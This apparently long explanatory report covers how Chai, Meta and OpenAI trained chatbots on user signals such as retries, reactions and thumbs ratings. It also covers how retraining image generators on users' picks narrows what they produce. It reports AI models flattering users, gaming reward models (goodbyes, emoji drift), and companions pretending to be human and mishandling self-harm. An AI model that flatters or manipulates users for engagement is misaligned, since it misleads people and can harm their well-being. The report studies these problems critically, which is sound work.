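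Conversation length is a poor measure of users' welfare. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the rest of the conversation was predicted to be more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and at least 50% longer after one in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already attached to a chatbot may both write such messages and talk for longer. But a reward model trained to predict continued conversation learns from correlations too. Chai also excluded the longest conversations from its measure of conversation length, because a few of them would have dominated the average, so the measure could not show what happened to the heaviest users.

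Retention has a similar problem, because users who keep returning are not necessarily doing well. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. Among the 439 people who completed a follow-up survey, those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start also used them more for companionship later. These findings do not prove that companions harm people, since those with little human company may have more reason to keep using one.

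### Chai since 2025

The number of drafts has grown. Beauchamp told Latent Space that Chai always generates more than one reply, aiming for 16, and picks the best, which is why the app shows replies all at once instead of word by word. As a simple example of a reward model, he described one that predicts whether the user will respond. He also said he could make any model 20% funnier to users just by training it to swear, and asked whether this was a real improvement or a superficial one.

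Chai also began to change the chatbot itself, so users' past choices affected even the first draft. According to Chai's timeline, in May 2023 the company used reinforcement learning to make chat sessions less likely to end. A month later it deployed a larger reward model, trained on 100 million user signals, to reduce retries and lengthen sessions. A newer method raised engagement by 15% in March 2025, and larger models raised screen time and revenue by 25% that December. Other companies have trained on user signals too, including Meta, which put its character chatbots through fifteen rounds of training on user traffic.

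Chai still judges its models mainly by whether people use them. Its *Post Training to Achieve SOTA MoE* (2026) reported a 4% increase in 30-day retention from a model that was serving about a billion messages a day. A more recent announcement describes reinforcement learning with ten times as much computing power. Unlike the 2023 test, neither announcement separates the effect of retries from that of other signals.

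In July 2026, when its revenue had passed $100 million a year, Chai (2026) said that a new safety system was meant to protect its customers' long-term well-being, but it gave no measurements of well-being. The company could collect some at fairly low cost. It has already assigned new users to different models and followed them for 30 days, so it could repeat the test and ask the users in each group how they are doing at the start and at the end. It would also have to survey people who had stopped using the app, because otherwise the final results would include only those who stayed.

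## Meta's character chatbots: fifteen rounds of training on user traffic

Meta runs a service much like Chai's. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create an AI character, give it a personality and share it with others. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the language model behind these characters, each meant to be more engaging than the last. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta tested each of the next eight on its users. Version 12 scored very highly on the reward model but did worse with users than the version before it.

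### One round of training

A round begins when Meta deploys a version and logs people's conversations with it. Software removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, discards near-duplicates, and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Trained annotators then compare pairs of possible replies, choose the more engaging one in each pair, and rewrite some of the poor ones.

Meta trains reward models on the annotators' choices, and a separate set of models to predict user signals such as a thumbs-up. For each logged conversation, a language model writes k candidate replies. Meta adds the reply with the highest reward score to the training data if the score reaches a fixed threshold, and otherwise discards all k. It trains the new version to imitate the kept replies, along with safety examples and general training data, then uses reinforcement learning to raise its reward scores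 further. If the new version passes offline tests, Meta compares it with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on each side.

This procedure combines best-of-n with a minimum standard, but it does not keep drawing replies until one passes, so conversations in which good replies are rare tend to drop out of the data. With eight candidates, a conversation has a 57% chance of contributing to the training data if one reply in ten would pass, and a 15% chance if one in 50 would. Nie and colleagues found that long conversations get systematically lower reward scores, so a fixed threshold probably removes more of them than of short ones.

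Users supply the conversations, but annotators do most of the judging. Nie and colleagues mention regenerating a reply as a user behaviour, but their table of tested signals omits it. The table lists continuing the conversation within ten minutes, love reactions, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. Meta may never have tried a retry label like Chai's.

### Results of the user tests

Meta measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at all. The table also gives each version's win rate, how often the reward model scored its reply above the previous version's reply to the same prompt.

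| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
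| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Only six rose on both measures, because version 8 lost a little breadth, but within the margin of error. Versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 gained more than the margin of error on both.

New features produced some of these gains. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. Version 10 also sent pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for its gain. Choosing better text may have contributed little to the gains of these two versions.

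Depth can also rise without anyone using the chatbot more. Suppose 50 users send 10 messages each in a week and another 50 send 100 each, for an average of 55. If ten of the light users dislike a new version and stop using it, the average among the rest rises to 60, a 9% increase in depth. Breadth would fall, so a gain on both measures is better evidence than a gain in depth alone.

### What the engagement measures leave out

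A one-week test can't show whether people keep using the characters. In Chai's 30-day test, the label that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at keeping users. Neither of Meta's measures covers the accuracy of replies or users' well-being. The table of results for all 15 versions shows how often the model refused harmless requests but not how often it wrote harmful replies.

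Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Meta's AI companions and reported that they discussed self-harm, ignored requests for support and pretended to be real people. It recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that Meta decided in January 2026 to cut off teenagers' access to AI characters until a revised version was ready.

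Training for engagement did not necessarily cause these problems, because Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, according to The Decoder. But a chatbot could behave in all these ways while both breadth and depth of engagement went up.

### How version 12 failed

On prompts from user traffic, the reward model preferred version 12 to version 11 in 70.7% of cases, the highest win rate of any version. But in the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Version 12's win rate of only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from conversations with contractors and Meta's own specialists, was a warning sign. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had fitted the model too closely to the user conversations the reward model was based on, and had pushed it towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably.

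If engagement counts as the true value, this was a small reversal. The margin of error on the loss of depth is 2.7 points, so the real loss may have been close to zero.

Meta's reward models went out of date quickly, which made a failure of this kind more likely. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched the annotators' choices on 72.5% of pairs from the last batch in its training data, but on only 57.2% of pairs from the next batch, collected in October. On pairs from live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Retraining on the new batch restored most of the accuracy.

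Nie and colleagues also describe a jump in emoji use around versions 11 and 12, which they corrected by changing the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data. The size of the jump is unclear because their results table shows emoji in 16.7% of version 12's replies, fewer than the 20.2% for version 10. They may have seen the jump on a different set of prompts.

The reward model was probably not the only cause of the increase in emoji. In a separate experiment, Meta removed all emoji from replies before scoring them, so emoji could not affect the scores. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues explain that the model imitates the style of earlier messages in a conversation, and training can amplify this tendency.

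### The 65% rule

After version 12, Meta decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. This limits each round to a small change. A version at the limit changes about as much as if Meta had kept the better of two drafts for every reply, since the better of two drafts outscores a third, independent draft two thirds of the time.

Even if each round's effect is limited, the effects can accumulate over many rounds. Suppose that in each of eight rounds a model learned to reproduce the better of two of its own drafts, always according to the same judge. The final model's replies would be like the best of 2⁸, or 256, drafts from the original model. Meta collects new annotations for each round, so the judge changes, but the annotators still share some tastes, as Arena's voters do.

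The evidence for 65% as the right limit is also weak. Three versions exceeded it on user traffic, and two of them, versions 11 and 14, were among the most successful. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, although version 14 had a win rate of 68.1%. The rule fits better with a second kind of reward model, which takes both replies as input together. Under that model, version 12 had a win rate of 66.8% and version 14 had a win rate of 64.0%.

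The gap in win rates between the two kinds of traffic separates the failure from the successes more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap as a warning too. Neither rule has been tested much, because only one version has failed.

### Why Meta did not optimize for thumbs-up

In a small study, the models that predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. Meta uses both as additional scores when it ranks candidate replies. It decided against raising them directly through reinforcement learning, partly because of version 12 and partly because Nie and colleagues had found several biases in the signals:

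- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and wait for the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-up prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Thumbs-up often come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions by recognizing the topic.
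- The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

The preferences for farewells and long answers can change which candidate is chosen. The topic and the user's earlier mood matter less for that choice because they are the same for all the candidates in a conversation. But they can determine which conversations clear a threshold, and the training data would then come disproportionately from users who were already happy.

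When a user retries, a company could avoid the problems of topic and mood by comparing the reply the user rejected with the one the user kept, because both follow the same messages.

### Training on love reactions

Meta did optimize for a user reaction in its general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the heart-shaped "love" reaction, which users give to about one reply in 1,000. New users who gave more love reactions were more likely to be active in their second week. Across ten earlier models, the average scores from a reward model trained to predict the reaction closely tracked the changes in love reactions in A/B tests, with a correlation of 0.95.

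Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the love reward.

| Weight on love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

People often give a love reaction as they leave, and both love-trained versions learned to end conversations. These versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said hello and then wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the most weight on love sometimes said goodbye in every message, typically when the user's request was unclear.

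The goodbyes explain little of the increase in love reactions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a love reaction. Even if the word caused the whole difference, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Removing the goodbyes, the most obvious symptom, would therefore have left most of the training's effect in place.

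The love model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues thought it was useful mainly for tone. They recommend combining it with separate checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety. The loss of helpfulness in the table was measured by another reward model, trained on expert annotators' choices. It shows that users' reactions and experts' judgments diverged, but not how much worse off the users were.

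### Learning from what users write next

Users send follow-up messages far more often than they leave reactions, and these messages can explain what was wrong with a reply. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, users tried again with a correction or more detail. Another 4.8% repeated the same request, the typed equivalent of pressing retry, and only 1.25% expressed praise.

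Jin and colleagues had a small Llama model rewrite its unsatisfactory replies using the users' next messages, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. OpenAI's o3 model compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original answers. Before this training, the model won 32.5% of the comparisons. Training on replies regenerated from scratch raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites guided by the user's next message raised it further, to 52.0%.

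Most of the benefit depended on filtering. Training on rewrites guided by users' proposed changes improved the win rate by 23.4 points when reward models filtered out poor examples, including rewrites they scored lower than the original. Without filtering, the improvement was only 2.5 points.

Praise also needs filtering. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In logs from Chatbot Arena, many of the praised replies had complied with a jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safety rules. Training the small model Vicuna to favour praised replies and avoid criticized ones did not change its score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but lowered its score on the harder WildBench from 26.0 to 21.3. Another small model, Mistral, improved on both when trained on WildChat.

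Liu and colleagues also had the stronger GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, both with and without the complaint. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored higher on MT-Bench (6.86 versus 6.38) but lower on WildBench (23.4 versus 28.0) when trained on the answers written with the complaint. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Jin and colleagues may have got better results because they filtered the rewrites, and because a small model revising its own work has more to learn from a complaint than GPT-4o-mini does.

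A filter that discarded surprising feedback would also remove many complaints about mistakes the model does not detect. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, point out that feedback that differs greatly from a model's predictions may be noise or may contain something the model has yet to learn, and the model cannot distinguish the two. Their system groups similar requests and has the model predict what users will ask it to change. If the predictions are close, the system usually trains the model directly on the feedback. If they are far off, it trains a separate critic to suggest revisions and leaves the answering model unchanged.

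## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta decided against training its characters directly on thumbs-up, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery. OpenAI did train on them, in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users' ratings had helped to train the updated model, and a small group of users had liked it in a test, which counted in favour of releasing it.

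### How ChatGPT collects choices

OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT as a free research preview "to get users' feedback" and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, recorded its feedback controls as of May 2023. Users could give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a comment. When they regenerated a reply, they were asked whether the new one was better, worse or the same.

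The answer to that question shows whether the user liked the second reply more than the first, which Chai's retry label does not. But ChatGPT also asked the question when the first reply had failed to load. In the forum post *Extend*, a user who often regenerated after server errors complained of having nothing to compare. *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion* warned that people in this position would think the question was about speed.

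ChatGPT also sometimes shows two replies side by side and asks which one the user prefers. One version of this prompt, quoted in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, describes the choice as feedback on a new version of ChatGPT. Another, quoted in *Stupid Feature*, describes it only as a way to help improve ChatGPT. The user who quoted it often had to choose between two wrong answers, the usual weakness of best-of-n. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, another user admits to skipping the comparison or picking at random when short of time. Random picks weaken a shared preference without reversing it. If 30% of users pick at random and 60% of the rest prefer the more flattering reply, users still choose that reply 57% of the time.

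Users can only guess what happens to most of these choices. In the thread *How does the Feedback really work?*, one person claimed that a thumbs-down lowers the account's rating, but others dismissed this. Another thought that side-by-side choices go into reinforcement learning. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI trained reward models for GPT-4 on replies that users had flagged as non-factual, along with other labelled comparisons. In its two posts on the April update, OpenAI describes using thumbs ratings as a reward in training, and both thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices to test new versions. It doesn't mention retries or the question about regenerated replies in either post.

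The current policy, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, says that personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans share their conversations for training by default. Users can turn this off in the setting "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, nor, by default, on business accounts or requests sent through its API. But if someone who has opted out rates a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. So for most people who have opted out, OpenAI can still train only on the conversations they felt strongly enough to rate. The policy does not say whether OpenAI uses the rating as a reward, the text as an example, or both.

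### What changed in training

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared in the week of the withdrawal and said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail on training and the decision to release the update.

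OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The balance between the rewards determines which replies become more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory (what ChatGPT remembers about a user). OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

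Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. A simple example shows how several harmless changes can still add up to a harmful one. Suppose that the old rewards score a frank reply 0.20 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.08. Any one of them leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.12. All three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely. (OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

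### Approved twice by the same judge

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used the model, and the results were good. This was unsurprising because the model had just been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings. If users overrate flattering replies, training on their ratings teaches the model to flatter, and the test then counts the flattery as a success. As with votes on Arena, testing the update on more people would not have removed this error.

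Meta's A/B test could catch the failure of version 12 because it measured users' engagement, while the reward model had learned mainly from annotators. In OpenAI's case, the thumbs ratings in both the training data and the test came from the same kind of people in the same situation.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers, who try out each model by hand, said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not asked the testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favourable numbers, and it released the update because users in the test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

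OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. On Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback helped persuade OpenAI to act that weekend, so some users had noticed the problem. OpenAI does not say what they objected to. In its first post, it says it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This suggests that someone may enjoy a compliment and click thumbs-up, then be tired of compliments two days later. Both the training reward and the test relied heavily on the first reaction.

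### What the case leaves open

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of users make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

To find out how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to run an ablation, which means retraining the model with one change left out and everything else the same. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight versions. OpenAI has published no such experiment, and it didn't report in either post how much more often the new version flattered people than the old one did.

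Sycophancy can also enter a model before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it after each training stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks on factual questions, opinions and personal dilemmas. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. The largest rise after the imitation stage was 11.7 points, for one model on the opinion benchmark, and it came from a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

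These results make it harder to blame all flattery on users, but they provide little evidence about the April update. Yang and colleagues tested small models with published training data, while OpenAI added live feedback to a model that people were already using. A model may also pick up older preferences from the examples it imitates. OpenAI says its examples include answers written by existing models, which may have learned to please people.

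### Experiments on people's preference for flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that users reward flattery and that it harms them. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of them.

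Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such conflicts, read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions, and wrote a message to the other person. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the disapproving one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

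| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects are statistically significant. Of the people who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

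If a company had run the live chat as an A/B test and compared the two versions by perceived quality and intention to return, it would have released the sycophantic one. It would have seen the harm only by asking about the conflict. If a good answer to someone at fault helps them make amends, then choosing by approval selects the worse version here, an example of Goodhart's law.

Asking users whether a reply was biased would probably not have helped, because participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much. Changing the tone from warm to neutral did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to apologize. A company that removes gushing language but still endorses whatever users do may therefore leave most of the harm in place.

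The experiments compare endorsement with disapproval and have no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel confident. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem but are less realistic. Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions but did not check whether anyone later apologized.

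Yang and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results, in which sycophantic models misled beginners trying to solve problems and made people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme.

### OpenAI's remedies

Some of the changes OpenAI announced rely on judgments other than user approval. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update.

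OpenAI also planned remedies that would collect more approval from users: an optional early testing phase for volunteers, more ways to give feedback before a release, and a choice of default personalities. Volunteers may notice faults that a short A/B test misses, particularly if OpenAI asks them about sycophancy. But people who like flattery can ask for more testing of a model that flatters them and pick the most agreeable personality.

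OpenAI also said it would put much more weight on long-term satisfaction. This should help against flattery that users tire of, but less against flattery they keep enjoying, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more inclined to return to the sycophantic model.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the remedies have worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the models that ChatGPT adopted in August 2026, has sections on emotional reliance and factual errors but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may test for sycophancy without publishing the results.

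The same report describes a safer way to use feedback. OpenAI built a test set from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. A model with web access then checked new answers to the same requests, and the larger GPT-5.6 model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor. Users' flags only determined which requests were tested, so their approval did not affect the score. The method depends on users noticing errors, and users who enjoy flattery are unlikely to flag it.

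### Flattery in newer models

Open praise seems to have declined. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites an audit in which simulated users held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. The average intensity of praise and sycophancy was 1.66 with GPT-4o and 0.78 with its successor, GPT-5.

Klem and Peters looked for subtler forms of sycophancy in four newer chatbots. They used 1,000 of the Reddit posts whose writers had been at fault, and checked whether each reply validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's version of events. They also described 1,000 other conflicts from both sides and counted how often a chatbot told both people they were not at fault. They ran all the tests in the consumer apps and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. The table gives the share of sycophantic results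 across all four measures.

| Chatbot | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the API, which matters because nearly all published tests of sycophancy use the API. Companies may give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, though the experiment could not identify the cause. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app, where it cleared both sides in 43% of conflicts, compared with 82.3% through the API.

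All the posts were about personal conflicts, so ChatGPT's figure does not show that it flatters people in four fifths of ordinary conversations. The figure also counts a reply as validation if it acknowledges someone's feelings before criticizing them, which may simply be kind. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT-5.3.

Sycophancy results depend heavily on the test. Klem and Peters note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on one benchmark and the least on another. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) adds that scores change substantially when the user's input is a question instead of a statement, and that researchers rarely check whether their automatic judges match human judgments of sycophancy.

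Newer chatbots seem to resist best when a user is clearly wrong. In September 2026, a journalist writing TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* tried five ways to get flattery from ChatGPT. It refused to agree that people use only 10% of their brains and advised against quitting a secure job for an untested idea, but after one short conversation it judged the journalist's intelligence to be clearly above average. A larger test in Würzburg, Germany, asked several chatbots 192 questions in which someone defended their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour. A Bulgarian news report, БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, says the chatbots objected in nine cases out of ten, though some gave way in morally grey areas, such as white lies to a partner. The models in that test were at least a year old.

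Users can also get a more flattering answer by asking again. Klem and Peters sent every prompt to each app three times, in separate conversations. For about a third of the Reddit posts, a chatbot softened its criticism in some but not all of its three replies, so a user who dislikes a blunt reply has a fair chance of getting a gentler one by regenerating it. The chatbots were more consistent about whether they cleared both sides of a conflict, which varied between attempts in only 8.6% of cases.

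## Image generators retrained on the pictures users pick

Meta and OpenAI turned users' reactions into rewards before training on them. A developer can instead train the next image generator directly on the pictures that users kept from the last one. The users' taste still shapes the new model, without a reward model or any record of the rejected pictures. If the developer repeats this often enough, even a moderate preference can eliminate almost every other kind of picture from the model's output.

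### From a grid of four to a training set

The image generator Midjourney produces a grid of four pictures in response to a prompt. Users can separate their favourite from the grid with buttons labelled U1 to U4, as Midjourney explains on its help pages. Users who like none of them can press a re-generate button to get a new grid, according to *Variation and Upscale Functions in Midjourney* (2024), a beginner's guide from ASLA, an association of landscape architects.

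Many people have done this in a public channel on the chat platform Discord. *JourneyDB* (2023) is a dataset of pictures and prompts downloaded from that channel. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) that the dataset includes only the Midjourney pictures users had chosen to enlarge. They add that LAION-5B, a very large collection of pictures from the web, already contains AI-generated ones, and that the LAION-Aesthetics datasets contain generated pictures selected by a reward model.

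An image generator learns to imitate the mix of pictures in its training data. If sunsets are twice as common among users' picks as among the old model's pictures, a new model trained on the picks will produce about twice as many sunsets. The rejected pictures affect the new model only because they are missing from its training data.

### The choice rule and the retraining step

Ferbach and colleagues give every picture x an appeal r(x). When a user sees K pictures, the probability of picking x is

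exp(r(x)) / (the sum of exp(r) over all K pictures).

Users usually pick the most appealing picture. If one of two pictures has 1.1 points more appeal, they pick it about 75% of the time, because exp(1.1) is about 3, which makes the odds three to one.

The developer then trains a new model on the picks. Ferbach and colleagues assume that training works perfectly, so the new model produces each picture exactly as often as it appears among the picks. With K pictures per grid, a picture can become at most K times as likely in one round, the same limit as in best-of-n. The limits multiply over several rounds, so five rounds with grids of four can make a picture up to 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely as in the original model.

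The formula becomes simpler when K is very large. The total appeal of the grid then hardly varies from one grid to the next, so a picture's chance of winning depends only on its own appeal. If P(x) is the old probability of a picture, the new one is

P(x) × exp(r(x)) / (the average of exp(r) over the old model's pictures).

Each round multiplies a picture's probability by the exponential of its appeal, r(x), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After t rounds, the total factor before rescaling is exp(t × r(x)).

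Reinforcement learning from human feedback can produce exactly the same distribution. It usually maximizes the reward r(x) minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The optimal model multiplies each starting probability by exp(r(x)/β), so retraining for t rounds on users' picks is equivalent to setting β to 1/t. Each round of retraining therefore weakens the penalty without anyone having to decide that it should, whereas a developer using reinforcement learning chooses β deliberately.

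### From half of all pictures to 95%

Suppose a model draws in two styles, A and B, and produces each half of the time. Users see two pictures and, when the styles differ, pick A 75% of the time. If p is the share of A, both pictures are in style A with probability p², and the styles differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of A among the picks is

p² + 0.75 × 2p(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5p².

This becomes the new model's share of A. The table also shows what happens with larger grids and the same difference in appeal.

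| Round | Two pictures | Four pictures | Very many pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 69% | 75% |
| 2 | 74% | 84% | 90% |
| 3 | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| 4 | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 95% | 99% | 99.6% |

Each user in this example only picked the better of two pictures, and none of them wanted 95% of the pictures to be in style A. Given the choice, they would still have picked B a quarter of the time, but by the fifth round only 10% of pairs contain a picture in style B.

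The 75% could also mean that three quarters of users always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. The calculation is the same when each choice is between two pictures. After five rounds, the users who always prefer B would find no B in nine pairs out of ten.

### What the theorems prove

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (the variance of exp(r)) / (its highest value).

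If exp(r) in the example is 3 for style A and 1 for style B, its average starts at 2, its variance starts at 1, and its highest value is 3. With two pictures per choice, the average is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.17 in the first round, and it actually rises by 0.25. Selection gradually reduces the differences in appeal that it depends on, so by the fifth round the variance has fallen to 0.2 and the guaranteed rise to 0.03.

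If the developer keeps training only on the pictures users pick, average appeal approaches its maximum and the variance of appeal falls to zero. The model eventually produces only the most appealing pictures that the first model could make, and even slightly less appealing kinds disappear. Some variety can survive if several kinds of picture are equally the most appealing, because they keep their original proportions to one another.

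Adding other data to every round prevents this. Suppose people made some of the training pictures, half of them in style A, and the rest are users' picks from pairs. Style A then settles at 54% if picks make up a quarter of the training data, 62% if they make up half, and 90% if they make up nine tenths.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with such a mixture, average appeal still ends up higher than in the original data. They also prove that the model can move only a limited distance from that data if picks make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of images in each grid. For grids of four, that means less than a quarter. If picks make up a fifth, the divergence never exceeds 1.39 nats, however many rounds of retraining follow, which is the same amount of selection pressure a user applies by accepting one draw in four.

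### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They trained an image generator on 50,000 of the photographs. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 pictures, a simulated judge kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. The judge's ratings came from an image classifier with about 92% accuracy.

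In one version, the judge preferred pictures that the classifier considered likely to be airplanes. Within ten rounds, the generator produced almost nothing else.

The other version selected pictures that the classifier could identify confidently, regardless of class. Average confidence rose, as the theory predicts, but the class proportions also became increasingly unequal over 20 rounds. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so selecting for confidence also favoured those classes. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and confidence still rose before levelling off.

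### Why the result is both reassuring and worrying

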